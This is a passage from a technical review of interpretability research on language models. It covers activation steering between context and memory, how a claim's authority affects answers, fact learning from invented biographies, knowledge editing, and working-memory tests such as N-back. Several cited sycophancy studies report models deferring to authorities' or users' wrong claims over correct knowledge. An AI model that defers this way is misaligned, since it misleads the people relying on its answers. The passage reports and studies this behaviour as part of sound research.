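The researchers then learned a single direction in the residual stream at layer 16. They removed the instruction from the prompt and set the amount of this direction to 6 to make the model answer from context, or −6 to make it answer from memory. The model got 83% of pairs right, compared with 95% when it had the written instruction. With the same direction, the version of the model without the special training got 73% right. Minder and colleagues found similar directions in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B, and suggest that such a direction is fundamental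 to how models choose between sources.

There is strong evidence that this direction controls which source the model follows. But the researchers derived it from prompts that state which source to follow, and most prompts contain no such instruction. They also chose the values 6 and −6 because they worked well on validation data. A model could respond to this direction when a researcher sets it and still settle ordinary conflicts in another way.

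### Changing only the authority of a claim

*How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (Shih, Winnicki and Cao, 2026) tests whether a model uses such a direction when nobody has set it. The prompts contain a false claim and end with a question, such as "What color is the grass? Answer: The grass is". The high-authority version says "The grass is definitely purple", and the low-authority version says "There is an unverified rumor that the grass is purple". The researchers compared the model's scores for 12 colors. Qwen2.5-7B followed the claim in 90% of high-authority prompts and 14% of low-authority ones.

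Other studies disagree about how much authority matters:

- Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, found that three models followed wrong hints about medical questions more often when the supposed source had more expertise.
- *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) reports that models agreed with a user's wrong opinion regardless of the user's claimed expertise.
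- In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), four of five models followed a single source about equally often whether it sounded certain or not. They did so at least 94% of the time, which left little room for an effect.

The type of cue may explain part of the disagreement. Shih and colleagues also varied the source's credibility, the evidence cited, the number of people who agreed, and the speaker's own confidence. Changing "I might be wrong" to "I am certain" shifted Qwen's choices by only about one percentage point. Position also matters. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) found that moving an authority's wrong claim from the start of the prompt to the end, without changing the text, increased deference by up to 9.9 points. Comparisons of authority therefore need prompts that are otherwise identical.

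#### Estimating the direction without a conflict

To find a direction for authority, Shih and colleagues used prompts in which the claim was true. At each layer, they averaged the activations at the final token over high-authority prompts and subtracted the same average for low-authority prompts.

Using true claims separates authority from the model's choice between the prompt and its stored knowledge. When the claim is true, the high-authority and low-authority versions both lead to "green". In conflict prompts, the high-authority version usually leads to "purple" and the low-authority version to "green", so the difference between them would also reflect the answer the model is about to give.

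#### Reading the direction and adding it

On conflict prompts, the size of an activation's component along the authority direction helped separate cases where Qwen followed the context from cases where it followed memory. Like a successful probe, this result shows that the information can be decoded from the activation, but it doesn't show that the direction causes Qwen's choice.

The researchers next steered the model by adding the direction to its activations on low-authority prompts. At layer 21, adding four times the average difference between high- and low-authority prompts raised context-following from 0.14 to 0.76. Subtracting three times the difference on high-authority prompts lowered it from 0.90 to 0.06. Random vectors of the same length had much smaller effects. The color named in the prompt gained more than any other in 76% of cases, so the effect didn't depend on a preference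 for a particular color.

These changes are three or four times the average natural difference. After the subtraction, the model followed the claim less often than in ordinary low-authority prompts (0.06 against 0.14). Steering shows that later layers respond to the direction, but perhaps only at values that don't normally occur.

#### Exchanging the values that occur naturally

The last test used only values from real runs. For each pair of prompts, the researchers swapped the amounts of the authority direction in the two activations, which is an interchange intervention along one direction. They did this at eight layers in turn (every second layer from 10 to 24 in Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B, and from 12 to 26 in OLMo-2-7B), always inserting amounts from the unedited runs. Swapping the amounts at a single layer had a smaller effect.

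Let H and L be the shares of high- and low-authority prompts on which the model follows the context. Let H′ and L′ be the same shares after each prompt has received the amounts from its partner. The researchers combined the two changes into one score:

*gap closure = ((L′ − L) + (H − H′)) / (H − L)*

Because the score adds both changes, it can reach 200%. With H at 0.90 and L at 0.10, for example:

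| Result of the exchange | H′ | L′ | Gap closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0% |
| The gap shrinks by half | 0.70 | 0.30 | 50% |
| The gap vanishes | 0.50 | 0.50 | 100% |
| Complete reversal | 0.10 | 0.90 | 200% |

The exchange closed 68% of the gap in Qwen, 56% in Llama and 30% in OLMo. The score would be 200% if all of authority's influence ran through the exchanged amounts and the exchange captured it fully, so these percentages are not the share of authority's effect that runs through the direction. In Qwen, each kind of prompt moved on average only about a third of the way toward its partner's behavior. Most of the effect must therefore take routes that this intervention doesn't change. The test adds to the steering results by providing evidence that differences of natural size along the direction affect the choice.

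Random directions closed almost none of the gap, but they are a weak control because activations hardly vary along most of them. Shih and colleagues also built controls from differences between real activations, with the authority direction removed. The authority direction's effect was 2.9 times that of the strongest such control in Llama and 2.2 times in OLMo. The paper gives a ratio of 18 for Qwen in one place, but the values in its appendix imply about 7. A third control used random directions weighted toward those along which activations vary most. The authority direction's effect was 7 times that of this control in Qwen, 1.2 times in Llama and only marginally larger in OLMo. The evidence for a direction specific to authority is therefore good in Qwen and considerably weaker in Llama and OLMo.

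#### More directions, less specificity

The researchers took up to three extra directions from the differences between high- and low-authority conflict prompts, then tested them in Qwen on 24 subjects they had not used before. Gap closure rose from 65% when they exchanged one direction to 138% with two and 167% with four. Taken alone, this would suggest that authority occupies a subspace of several dimensions.

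The control with shuffled labels doesn't support that reading. The researchers randomly assigned the activations to "high" and "low" groups and built new sets of directions from those groups. With two directions, all 99 shuffled sets did at least as well as the real one. With four, 66 of the 99 did. The extra directions can therefore change which source the model follows even when they are built without correct information about authority. One likely reason is that they come from conflict prompts, where the activations also reflect which answer the model is about to give.

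### Moving a direction or its values to another task

Shih and colleagues tested whether Qwen has one general direction for authority by applying a direction learned from color questions to questions about what objects are made of. The two tasks share no possible answers. On material questions, the exchange closed 9% of the gap with the color direction and 57% with a direction learned from material questions. The strongest control closed 4%. On color questions, the material direction closed 21% and the color direction 74%.

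In these tests, the exchanged amounts always came from the task being evaluated. A separate experiment kept the material direction but inserted amounts measured in color prompts. This closed 68% of the gap on material questions (unrelated to Qwen's 68% on the color task). When the researchers broke the link between the amounts and high or low authority, inserting them closed 8% of the gap.

The amounts seem to encode little more than whether authority is high or low. Inserting the average amount across all high- or low-authority color prompts closed 70% of the gap, at least as much as inserting amounts from individual prompts did. "High" and "low" can therefore transfer from one task to another, provided the second task supplies its own direction. This is a weaker result than finding one authority direction that the model uses everywhere. The researchers also selected these comparisons from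 a larger set after seeing the original result, so the comparisons need a fresh test.

The tasks could still have something in common despite the weak transfer. The two directions came from prompts that differed in more than their subject, and the tasks could share a nonlinear representation of authority that appears as a different direction in each. Minder and colleagues found better transfer between datasets, perhaps because their prompts replaced an implicit cue with an explicit choice between sources.

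### Information that is encoded but has little effect

Shih and colleagues found the sharpest contrast between decoding and use in questions about states and countries. They learned an authority direction on one set of questions and used it to distinguish high- from low-authority prompts in the other. A random high-authority prompt scored higher along this direction than a random low-authority one with probability between 0.995 and 1, where guessing would give 0.5.

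Authority also changed context-following, by 0.454 on country questions and 0.492 on state questions. But exchanging the amounts along the imported direction, one layer at a time, barely changed Qwen's choices. The largest effect at any of its 28 layers was 0.014 for countries and 0.038 for states.

A model can encode a claim's authority clearly while that authority has little influence on its answer. The researchers showed this by changing only the prompt, without intervening on activations. They added redundant statements that identified each entity with itself and told the model to output each answer unchanged. The facts and possible answers stayed the same, but the effect of authority fell to 0.120 for countries and 0.065 for states. The direction still distinguished high from low authority almost perfectly. Irrelevant padding suppressed the effect similarly.

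The near-zero swap results are weaker evidence than the decoding scores might suggest. Those swaps used imported directions at single layers, while the successful swaps on colors used the task's own directions at eight layers, and this difference in method may explain part of the contrast. Shih and colleagues leave open whether swaps at several layers would work for states and countries.

Joswin and colleagues instead describe a similar pattern as the erasure of knowledge. In their medical questions, a wrong hint from a high-status source made the correct answer harder to decode in a late layer. Inserting average activation vectors didn't reliably reverse the effect, but having the model write out its reasoning partly did. Such erasure can apply only to the activations of one run, because the weights haven't changed and the model can still recall the answer from another prompt.

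### Contradictions within the training data

A model can also learn two incompatible answers, so that the conflict is within its parametric memory and neither answer comes from the prompt. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) created such conflicts in *Where Knowledge Collides* by training GPT-2 XL and Qwen3-4B on short biographies of fictional people. Some people had two biographies that disagreed about their university or employer. The test prompt was the text the two biographies shared before they diverged.

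The researchers then patched one attention layer at a time, replacing its output with output from a prompt about another person who had attended one of the two universities and whose biography contained no contradiction. A patch succeeded if it made that university the model's first choice when it hadn't been before. In GPT-2 XL, patches usually succeeded in 10–20% of university cases and 5–15% of employer cases. The most effective layers were near the end of the model.

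A prompt about another person also introduces unrelated differences. To avoid this, Pham and colleagues trained a second copy of the original model on the same biographies without the contradictions, and took the activations for the same person from that copy. The highest success rate for employers rose from 17% to 27%, while the rates for universities hardly changed. In Qwen3-4B, patching succeeded in up to 70% of cases, and using the second copy gave no clear advantage in most layers.

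These results show that late attention outputs can change which of two learned answers the model gives, but not where it stores the conflict or how it normally resolves it. The researchers took the replacement activation from the position just before the answer, where a late layer may already have retrieved the university's name. Patching could then insert a finished answer without affecting how the model selects one. Pham and colleagues also don't explain why the model is more likely to give one version than the other. Each conflict had only two versions, with one biography for each, so the experiment can't show how repetition would affect the choice.

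## Training models on known facts

Nobody knows exactly which facts an ordinary language model was trained on, or in what form. If it answers "Where was Abraham Lincoln born?", it may have extracted the answer from a biography or been trained on that very question. Researchers can rule out the second explanation by writing the training text themselves, usually about invented people or places. They then know every fact the model was trained on, how often it appeared and in what wording, and can vary one of these while holding the others fixed.

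### Varied wording makes facts easier to extract

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography had six sentences, covering the person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work. They then fine-tuned the model on questions about half of the people, such as "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?", and tested it on questions about the other half, who had appeared only in the biographies.

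Allen-Zhu and Li kept the architecture and training settings the same and varied only the biographies:

| Biographies of each person | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One, with the sentences in the standard order | 9.7% |
| One, with the sentences shuffled once | 4.4% |
| The same six sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five with different wording, in the standard order | 41% |
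| Five with different wording, all shuffled | 96.6% |

The failures in the first row occurred despite good memorization. While processing a biography, the model predicted the first token of each attribute with over 99% accuracy. A model with 682 million weights also failed, even after 1,350 passes through the data. The number of times a fact is repeated and the variety of its wording are thus separate variables. A later part of the series, *Physics of Language Models* (2024), counts each appearance of a fact as an exposure, so a fact can have 1,000 exposures in one fixed wording or in constantly changing ones.

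Probes suggest why variety helps. With one biography per person in the standard order, a probe could identify the employer only about 2% of the time until the token just before the employer's name. With five varied and shuffled biographies, it almost always identified the employer before any of the six attributes had appeared. When the order is fixed, the model can predict the employer from the birth date and university that precede it, without linking it to the person's name, which is all a question provides. The accuracy figures are experimental evidence that varied text makes facts extractable, but the explanation relies on probes, which can't show what the model uses.

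Allen-Zhu and Li also improved accuracy by mixing questions into the original training. When they included the questions about half of the people, accuracy on the other half reached 86.6% with a single biography each. Giving varied biographies to only some of the people improved accuracy on the rest too.

### Learning the fact and learning the form of the request

In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) fine-tuned copies of Pythia-410M in two stages to separate these two kinds of learning. In the first stage, one copy was trained on invented capitals written only as statements, while another was trained on the same capitals written in five forms, including questions and "Capital of A: B". In the second stage, both copies received identical training on 1,000 new capitals, all written as statements.

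Both copies then completed "The capital of X is" correctly more than 99% of the time. On "- Capital of X:", a form neither stage had used, the copy trained on statements was never right and the other was right 97.7% of the time. This difference must come from the first stage, because the second was identical for both copies. Even a first stage with wrong answers raised average accuracy on two unfamiliar forms from 1.2% to 68.1%, so much of what carried over was knowledge of the form rather than of any fact.

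The researchers then replaced the vector just before the answer in the failing request with the one from the working statement. This raised accuracy from 0% to 96.3%, while a random vector of the same size did not improve accuracy. The entire effect probably can't be explained by the replacement vector already containing the answer, although it might have. Adding a single direction to the original vector raised accuracy to 92.1%, and a direction derived from birth years worked nearly as well on capitals (91.0%).

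They also shifted this vector during the second stage of training but not afterward. Accuracy on "The capital of X:" rose from 2.4% to 94.3%. A model's activations while it learns a fact can therefore affect which requests later retrieve that fact.

### What changes while a model learns facts

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, used similar biographies to follow learning over time. They trained an eight-layer model with 44 million weights and tested it on biographies in wordings it hadn't seen for that person. Its prediction error on the attributes went through three phases:

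1. The error fell quickly as the model learned how common each attribute value was.
2. The error then stopped falling, at the level an ideal model would reach without knowing anything about individuals. If 100 employers were equally common, such a model would give each a probability of 1%.
3. The error fell again as the model learned which attributes belonged to which person.

The length of the plateau in the middle was nearly proportional to the number of people. To find out what changes during the plateau, Zucchet and colleagues applied patching to training. They trained a reference model and saved copies of it, called checkpoints, during training. They then trained a new model from scratch, replacing its attention patterns, which determine how much each token attends to the others, with those of one checkpoint throughout training. The new model still had to learn everything else.

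The new model learned without a plateau when it used attention patterns from after the plateau. It learned more slowly with patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 than with patterns from before any learning. Early in training, attention goes mainly to the words that indicate the type of attribute, which helps the model predict a typical employer but not a particular person's.

The experiment shows that suitable attention patterns are enough to remove the plateau. It doesn't identify which heads are responsible, because the researchers replaced all the patterns. They also found that attention to the name grew during the plateau. This fits their proposal that the model must connect the answer to the name before its MLP layers can store individual facts efficiently.

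Making some people appear more often than others in the training data shortened the plateau but slowed learning about the rare ones. Training on a subset of people before introducing everyone avoided much of this trade-off.

When the researchers fine-tuned the model on facts about new people, its recall of facts about the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. The attention patterns stayed stable, and a small network without attention behaved similarly, so the forgetting probably happens because new facts overwrite old ones in the MLP layers.

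### Facts that a model can recite but not combine

In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) studied a different failure in pretrained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model on 1,000 biomedical facts, after checking that it could answer fewer than 5% of questions about such facts. For example, one fact was that the gene IGFBP3 is expressed in embryo, and another was that the drug Mecasermin targets IGFBP3. To test whether the models could combine these two facts, the researchers asked which drug targets the genes expressed in embryo. The models recalled at least 98.6% of the single facts, but correctly answered only 8–18% of the questions that required combining two.

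The researchers used self-patching to find out whether the missing information was already in the model. They copied the vectors at the first entity, here "embryo", from one layer into another while the model processed the same question. This works on questions the model gets wrong, because it doesn't need activations from a correct run. Choosing the best pair of layers for each question raised average accuracy across six models from 12.1% to 44.4%.

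The first version of the paper, from July 2026, also tested a simple rule with only two fixed pairs of layers. It copied vectors from about 80% or 10% of the model's depth to roughly the middle, and average accuracy rose to 35.7%. The share of the best possible gain that the rule recovered is

*(fixed rule − no patch) / (best pair − no patch) = (35.7 − 12.1) / (44.4 − 12.1) = 73%*

The paper gives a range of 58–75% across models and tasks, but its scores imply 70–77%. On chained questions, the share is almost exactly 75% in all three Qwen models and 70% in all three Llama models, which is surprisingly regular for separate measurements. Dai, Rao and colleagues dropped the rule from their revised version, so the figure deserves little weight.

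#### Why the layer matters

A transformer runs its layers once, in order. Suppose the layers that can look up a gene's drug are around layer 14 of 28, but fine-tuning doesn't make the gene available at "embryo" until layer 22. The model could recite both facts but not chain them. Copying the vector from layer 22 back to layer 14 would give the middle layers the information they lacked. Further fine-tuning may not fix the problem, because once the model recites both facts correctly, the training error is too small to change the weights much.

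Copying a vector backward also gives the model another chance to process it, which might help even if no information was in the wrong layer. But copying vectors forward from early to middle layers also worked, and this skips layers instead of repeating them. When the researchers took the vectors from a prompt that asked only for the single fact, the same pairs of layers tended to work (a correlation of 0.80), so the useful information is already present when the model recites the fact. Asking Qwen2.5-7B to write out two reasoning steps raised its accuracy from 12.4% to 39.0%, perhaps because the written gene name re-enters the model at the first layer.

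The large gains from the best pair are weaker evidence than they seem, because a question counted as recovered if any pair of layers worked, and a model with 28 layers has 784 pairs. As a control, the researchers inserted vectors from an unrelated question, which raised accuracy in Qwen2.5-1.5B from 7.8% to 15.0%, compared with 44.0% for self-patching. But the control copied vectors only between matching layers, so it tested only 28 pairs per question, while a fair control would test all 784.

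The revised version includes a test that doesn't require a search. During fine-tuning, the researchers added a penalty that pulled the entity's vector at half depth toward its vector at three-quarters depth. Accuracy on chained questions, now measured without patching, rose from 8.5% to 16.6% in Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 9.6% to 18.7% in Qwen2.5-3B, and by about a fifth in two Llama models. Applying the same kind of penalty to the tokens just before the entity didn't help.

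This supports the idea that information at the entity must be available in the middle layers. However, in pilot runs on Qwen2.5-3B, pulling layer 18 toward layer 11 helped about as much as the reverse (15.9% against 15.3%). The benefit may come partly from making the layers' vectors more similar rather than from moving late information to an earlier layer. Most chained questions remained unanswered, so misplaced information is at best a partial explanation.

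### Editing one fact in a ring of facts

Researchers can also invent facts with a known structure to see how an edit affects related facts. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) arranged 2,048 entities in three different circular orders. For each order, they defined eight relations, which link an entity to its neighbors one to four steps away in either direction. They then trained a two-layer transformer on random paths through these facts.

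The facts constrain one another. If B comes after A and C comes after B, then C must be two steps after A. The trained model's vectors for the entities formed a ring that matched this structure. The researchers then used ROME to change one fact, such as which entity comes after A. They used one circular order for the edited facts, another for facts the editing method was meant to preserve, and the third to test for side effects.

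The edits distorted the ring and sometimes destroyed it, which the researchers call representation shattering. The model also became worse at recalling facts and inferring new ones. The damage grew with the distance between the old and new answers on the ring. Under ROME's formula, an edit also changes the output for any entity whose key overlaps with the edited entity's key. Neighbors on a ring probably have similar keys, which may be one reason for the damage.

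Some inconsistency is unavoidable here, because changing a single link contradicts the other facts about the same ring. Moving an entity further may also require a larger weight change, which could cause both the distorted vectors and the lost accuracy. The correlation between them therefore does not prove that the distortion causes the errors. Comparing near and far edits with weight changes of equal size would help separate these explanations.

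### Changing the data of a real model

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, apply the same logic to ordinary pretraining text. Their method requires the original training documents in order, and checkpoints saved with the optimizer state, the running values that the training algorithm uses to set the next update. It has three steps:

1. Select test items that show the behavior of interest at a certain checkpoint, such as facts the model has just learned.
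2. Find the documents before that checkpoint that may be responsible. For the capital of France, these could be all documents that mention both "France" and "Paris".
3. Change those documents, for example so that the two names no longer occur together, then retrain from the previous checkpoint and compare the result with the original model.

If the model becomes less likely to answer "Paris", the changed documents contributed to the answer but may not be its only cause. Nadkarni and colleagues used the method to study factual knowledge, gender bias and multiple-choice questions. They conclude that existing ways of finding relevant documents don't fully explain what a model can do. For example, a search for "France" and "Paris" would miss a document that describes Paris as "the French capital". The model may also have learned part of the fact before the stretch of training that the researchers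 changed.

### From a small model to a large one

An experiment on a small model or invented facts can show that a mechanism is possible, but not that a large pretrained model uses it, because the result may depend on the simplified data. Allen-Zhu and Li's 9.7% comes from a model that read one biography of each person, with the same wording and order on each of 540 passes through the data. Real training text describes many people in varied ways, and in their experiments, varied biographies of some people also helped the model extract facts about people who had only one. A large model may therefore be able to extract a fact that it saw in only one wording.

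Some of these studies include preliminary tests on larger models. Jang and colleagues found the same split between learning and retrieving facts in Pythia-1.4B and other model families, though the models still learned invented facts, through fine-tuning. Nishi and colleagues found similar shattering when they edited pretrained Llama and Mamba models' facts about the days of the week, which also form a ring. Zucchet and colleagues only speculate that similar plateaus occur when models train on natural text.

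A stronger test would check a falsifiable prediction about a large model. Researchers could use Nadkarni and colleagues' method to insert new facts into a stretch of real pretraining, with half the facts in one wording and half in five, and each fact shown the same number of times. If varied wording matters as much in large models as in small ones, the model should answer far more questions about the facts shown in five wordings.

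## Tests taken from research on human memory

Psychologists have tested memory with lists of letters and words for more than a century, and many of their tests also work on language models. These tests measure a model's contextual memory, because everything it has to remember is in the prompt. Models often make the same kinds of mistakes as people do, but the causes may differ. Researchers can intervene on a model to find them.

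### The N-back task and its lures

In the N-back task, a person sees a series of letters and decides for each one whether it matches the letter N places earlier. If N is 2 and the series is "r, t, k, r", the person has to compare the last "r" with "t", so the right answer is "no match". The first "r" is a lure, a letter that matches the current one but appears slightly more or fewer than N places earlier. Someone who answers "match" because of it has remembered the letter but confused its position. People get worse at the task as N grows, and lures cause most of their wrong "match" answers.

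If matches are rare, a person can score well by always answering "no match". Researchers therefore measure sensitivity, written d′, which compares the share of matches that get the answer "match" (the hit rate) with the share of non-matches that get it (the false-alarm rate):

*d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)*

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve where a share p of the area lies to the left. With a hit rate of 81% and a false-alarm rate of 23%, d′ is 0.88 − (−0.74), or 1.62. Equal rates give a d′ of 0, which is chance level.

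*Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) tested 15 models on this task, from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 families, with 70 million to 14 billion weights. Each series had 24 letters and four lures. The prompt showed the correct answer after every earlier letter, so one mistake couldn't lead to another. Median d′ fell from 2.57 at N = 1 to 0.91 at N = 4 and 0.52 at N = 6. At N = 2, the models answered "match" to a median of 79% of lures next to the target's position, but to 4% of other non-matches.

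The decline is surprising because the model doesn't have to hold the letters in a limited store. The whole series stays in the prompt, where attention can reach any letter. The failure must therefore occur when the model retrieves a letter or when it uses that letter to decide.

A model could also be doing the wrong task. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024) found that at least part of the gap in N-back scores between weaker and stronger models came from differences in how well they understood the instructions and kept to them. Gong checked for this by finding which value of N best fit each model's answers. It differed from the instructed value in only 14 of 90 cases, all involving small models at N = 4 or more.

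### Two explanations for the same mistake

On the precision account, attention fails to single out the target. A head may score the target's neighbors almost as high as the target because they are only one position away. If the target scores 2 and its neighbor 1, softmax gives them weights of 73% and 27%, so about a quarter of what the head passes on comes from the wrong letter. *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models* (2024) proposed this account for small transformers, drawing on a theory in psychology that attention, rather than storage, limits human working memory.

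On the interference account, attention finds the target, but content from other letters mixes in and corrupts the decision. Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2026) reported the first evidence for this in pretrained models in *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models*. They trained a two-layer transformer to solve working-memory tasks perfectly, but a varied set of pretrained models got worse as the memory load grew. Like people's errors, the pretrained models' errors were biased toward recent items and depended on the statistics of the stimuli.

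Xiong and colleagues conclude that models represent several items in overlapping form and have to suppress the irrelevant ones to read out the target, rather than simply copying it from the prompt. An intervention that suppressed information about the content of the stimuli improved performance, which is causal evidence that this information interferes with the task.

They also found that models with better working memory scored higher on standard benchmarks, and compared this to the link between working memory and general intelligence in people. But stronger models tend to do better on most tests, so the correlation alone is weak evidence for a similar link in models.

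A bias toward nearby items can't distinguish the two accounts, because both predict it. Average attention can't either, because it may peak at the target across all trials even if attention doesn't peak there on the trials the model gets wrong.

### Where attention goes when the model is wrong

Gong therefore looked at wrong answers separately. Gong first found the heads that affected the answer by patching one head at a time between two prompts that differed only in the target letter. One head usually dominated. At N = 2, it alone recovered 16–73% of the difference between the two runs, depending on the model. Gong then measured how much attention the top five heads gave to the target and to the letters just before and after it. Gong counted the heads as having located the target if they gave it at least as much attention as either neighbor.

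The precision account predicts that attention is off target when the model misses a match. It was off target on a median of only 16% of misses at N = 2, 7% at N = 3 and 8% at N = 4. On 41–57% of misses, attention was on the target but the heads' output already pointed to the wrong answer. On another 27–43%, the heads' output pointed to the right answer, but later layers did not preserve it.

Some results are far from these medians. In Qwen2.5-14B, the largest model tested, attention was off target on 68% of misses at N = 2 and 51% at N = 3. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was 45% at N = 3. Larger models seem to spread the task over more heads, so the top five may no longer represent how the model does the task. Either way, attention on misses provides little support for the interference account in the largest model. Llama models might be another exception. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive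 Tasks Given to Them?* found that attention to the letter to be retrieved peaked at 39% and 72% in two Qwen models but stayed below 10% in both Llama models, and could not explain the difference.

False alarms on lures looked quite different from misses. On 91–96% of them, a neighboring letter, usually the lure, received more attention than the target. Gong argues that these heads search for an earlier occurrence of the current letter, which is the target on a match trial and the lure on a lure trial, although the pattern at first seems to fit the precision account. Consistent with Gong's explanation, the heads located the target on about 90% of correctly answered matches but only about 25% of correctly answered non-matches. If so, the model makes false alarms by treating the repeated letter as a match without taking its distance into account.

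The model's residual stream contains the information about distance. A probe trained on it could tell matches from lures almost perfectly, scoring a random match above a random lure with probability 1.00 at N = 2 and 0.98 at N = 3. When matches and lures were ranked by the model's own preference between the two answers, these probabilities were only 0.63 and 0.58, where guessing would give 0.5. The probe also correctly labeled 95% (N = 2) and 86% (N = 3) of the lures that the model had mistaken for matches. In the four GPT-2 models at N = 3, it correctly labeled only 53–69% of such lures.

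### Sharper attention or weaker distractors

To test the accounts causally, Gong sharpened attention in one experiment and removed the distractors' content in another. Sharpening divides a head's attention scores by a number below 1, here 0.67, before they become weights. In the earlier example, the scores of 2 and 1 become about 3 and 1.5, and the target's weight rises from 73% to 82%.

To find the directions in the residual stream that encode letters, Gong averaged the activations for each of the 20 letters used and subtracted the overall mean, which gave a 19-dimensional subspace. For each decision, the intervention halved the activations' component in this subspace at every layer for the distractors, meaning every earlier letter except the target. This weakens the information about which letter each distractor was but leaves its position intact.

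The tests covered N = 2, 3 and 4 in all 15 models. Gong excluded two of these 45 combinations because performance was too close to chance, leaving 43.

| Intervention | Median change in d′ |
|---|---|
| Sharpen attention in the top three heads | +0.05 |
| Remove half of the distractors' letter content | +0.60 |
| Remove a random subspace of the same size instead | −0.03 |
| Replace the outputs of the top ten heads with their averages | −0.93 |
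| Replace the outputs of ten random heads in the same layers | 0.00 |

Weakening the distractors raised d′ in 42 of the 43 combinations. Across the 14 models with detailed results at N = 2 and 3, the median false-alarm rate fell from 23% to 9%, while the hit rate rose only from 81% to 83%. Qwen2.5-14B at N = 3 gained the most, with d′ rising from 1.60 to 3.38. Removing the target's own letter instead lowered d′ by a median of 1.54. Gong also repeated Xiong and colleagues' method, which removes a single direction, and found a median gain of only 0.11.

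The control with random heads worked less well in the smallest model, Pythia-70M. Averaging out ten random heads lowered d′ by more than 1 at both N = 2 and N = 3, so the result for the model's top heads is weak evidence about those heads in particular.

Removing the distractors' content can't be used to improve a model in practice, because the researcher has to know which letter is the target. This also makes the comparison with sharpening uneven. Removal spares the target, which gives the model information about which letter matters, whereas sharpening only strengthens whatever preference a head already has. On lure trials, where heads mostly prefer the lure, sharpening can send even more attention to the wrong letter. The precision account also predicts some benefit from removal, because if a head reads the wrong letter, removing that letter's content should reduce the damage.

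The results are therefore good evidence that distractor content causes errors and that blurred attention in the top heads isn't the main limit. They don't show whether some errors begin when a head selects the wrong letter. A fairer test would use the same knowledge of the target to move the heads' attention onto it during lure trials. If the false alarms persisted, misplaced attention in those heads couldn't be the cause.

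### Why removing distractors helps more

Gong explains the difference with a simple formula. The model's decision depends on a score that adds up the signal from the target, the letter content of the distractors, and noise. If a researcher removes a share α of the distractors' content, then

*d′ = (S + (1 − α)B) / √((1 − α)²D + Z)*

S is the difference that the signal makes between matches and non-matches. B is the bias from the distractors, which is negative when lures push non-matches toward the answer "match". D and Z are the variances that the distractors and the noise add to the score.

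Take S = 2, B = −0.5 and both variances equal to 1. With nothing removed,

*d′ = (2 − 0.5) / √(1 + 1) = 1.06*

With half of the distractor content removed,

*d′ = (2 − 0.25) / √(0.25 + 1) = 1.57*

Removing distractor content reduces both the bias and the variance. Sharpening a few heads can remove only the distractor content those heads pass on, which is little if they already attend mostly to the target. If they passed on 5% of the total, d′ would rise only to 1.11.

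The formula predicts that complete removal works best, with a d′ of 2 in this example, but in the experiments complete removal gave a smaller median gain than half removal (0.46 against 0.60). Gong doesn't derive the formula from any model's trained weights, so the formula gives a possible explanation for the result but doesn't establish what the models compute.

### A single layer does have a precision limit

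The precision account does describe very small transformers. Gong trained 300 models with one attention layer and no residual stream, and their d′ declined from 2.67 at N = 1 to 2.15 at N = 6.

Such a model outputs a weighted average of the letters, and an average with fixed weights can't show whether two letters are the same. Suppose "a" counts as 1 and "b" as 3, and the model weights the current letter and the target equally. The matches "aa" and "bb" give 1 and 3, which average 2. The non-matches "ab" and "ba" both give 2, so matches and non-matches have the same average. The model can detect a match only if its attention weights change when the letters match, and all positions in the prompt compete for those weights.

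A second layer removes the problem because the first layer can copy the target letter to the current position, and the second can then compare the two letters without competition from the rest of the series. With suitable positional encodings, two-layer models reached a d′ of 4.5–7.8 at every N.

Even in the one-layer models, the precision account explains only part of the decline. Replacing softmax with a method in which positions don't compete for weight raised and flattened the curve, as the account predicts. But a model's d′ was almost unrelated to how strongly its attention favored the target's position over neighboring ones (rank correlation −0.05), and sharpening attention made most of these models worse.

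The pretrained models in the study have between 6 and 48 layers, so the single-layer limit doesn't apply to them. Since two layers are enough to learn the task, the models' errors must come from what they learned in training rather than from a limit on what transformers can do.

### Recalling the next word in a list

In free recall, people study a list of words and then repeat them in any order. After recalling one word, they tend to recall another that was near it in the list. The next word is the most likely, but the word just before is also common, and the likelihood falls gradually with distance in both directions.

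Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) adapted this test for language models in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*. They gave a model 500 common English words in random order, repeated a word from the middle of the list, and measured the probability of each listed word coming next. Because a word's meaning can also affect these probabilities ("blue" may make "sky" likely wherever "sky" is in the list), they averaged them over 5,000 random orders to isolate the effect of position.

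They tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of four models with 7 to 9 billion weights. In five of the eight, the probability peaked at the word that had followed the repeated word in the list. The base version of Mistral mostly favored repeating the same word, and both versions of Llama had at most a slight preference for the next word.

Induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token that followed it, are an obvious candidate for the cause of this behavior. To rank all heads, the researchers showed each model a sequence of 1,000 tokens twice and measured how much attention each token in the second copy gave to the token after its first occurrence. They removed the 100 highest-ranked heads and, for comparison, 100 random heads from outside the top 300. The table gives the probability of the next word in the five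 models with a peak. For the instruction-tuned versions, the starting value was measured with one random head removed.

| Model | Start | Without 100 induction heads | Without 100 random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, base | 7.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B, tuned | 0.5% | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| Mistral 7B, tuned | 4.4% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
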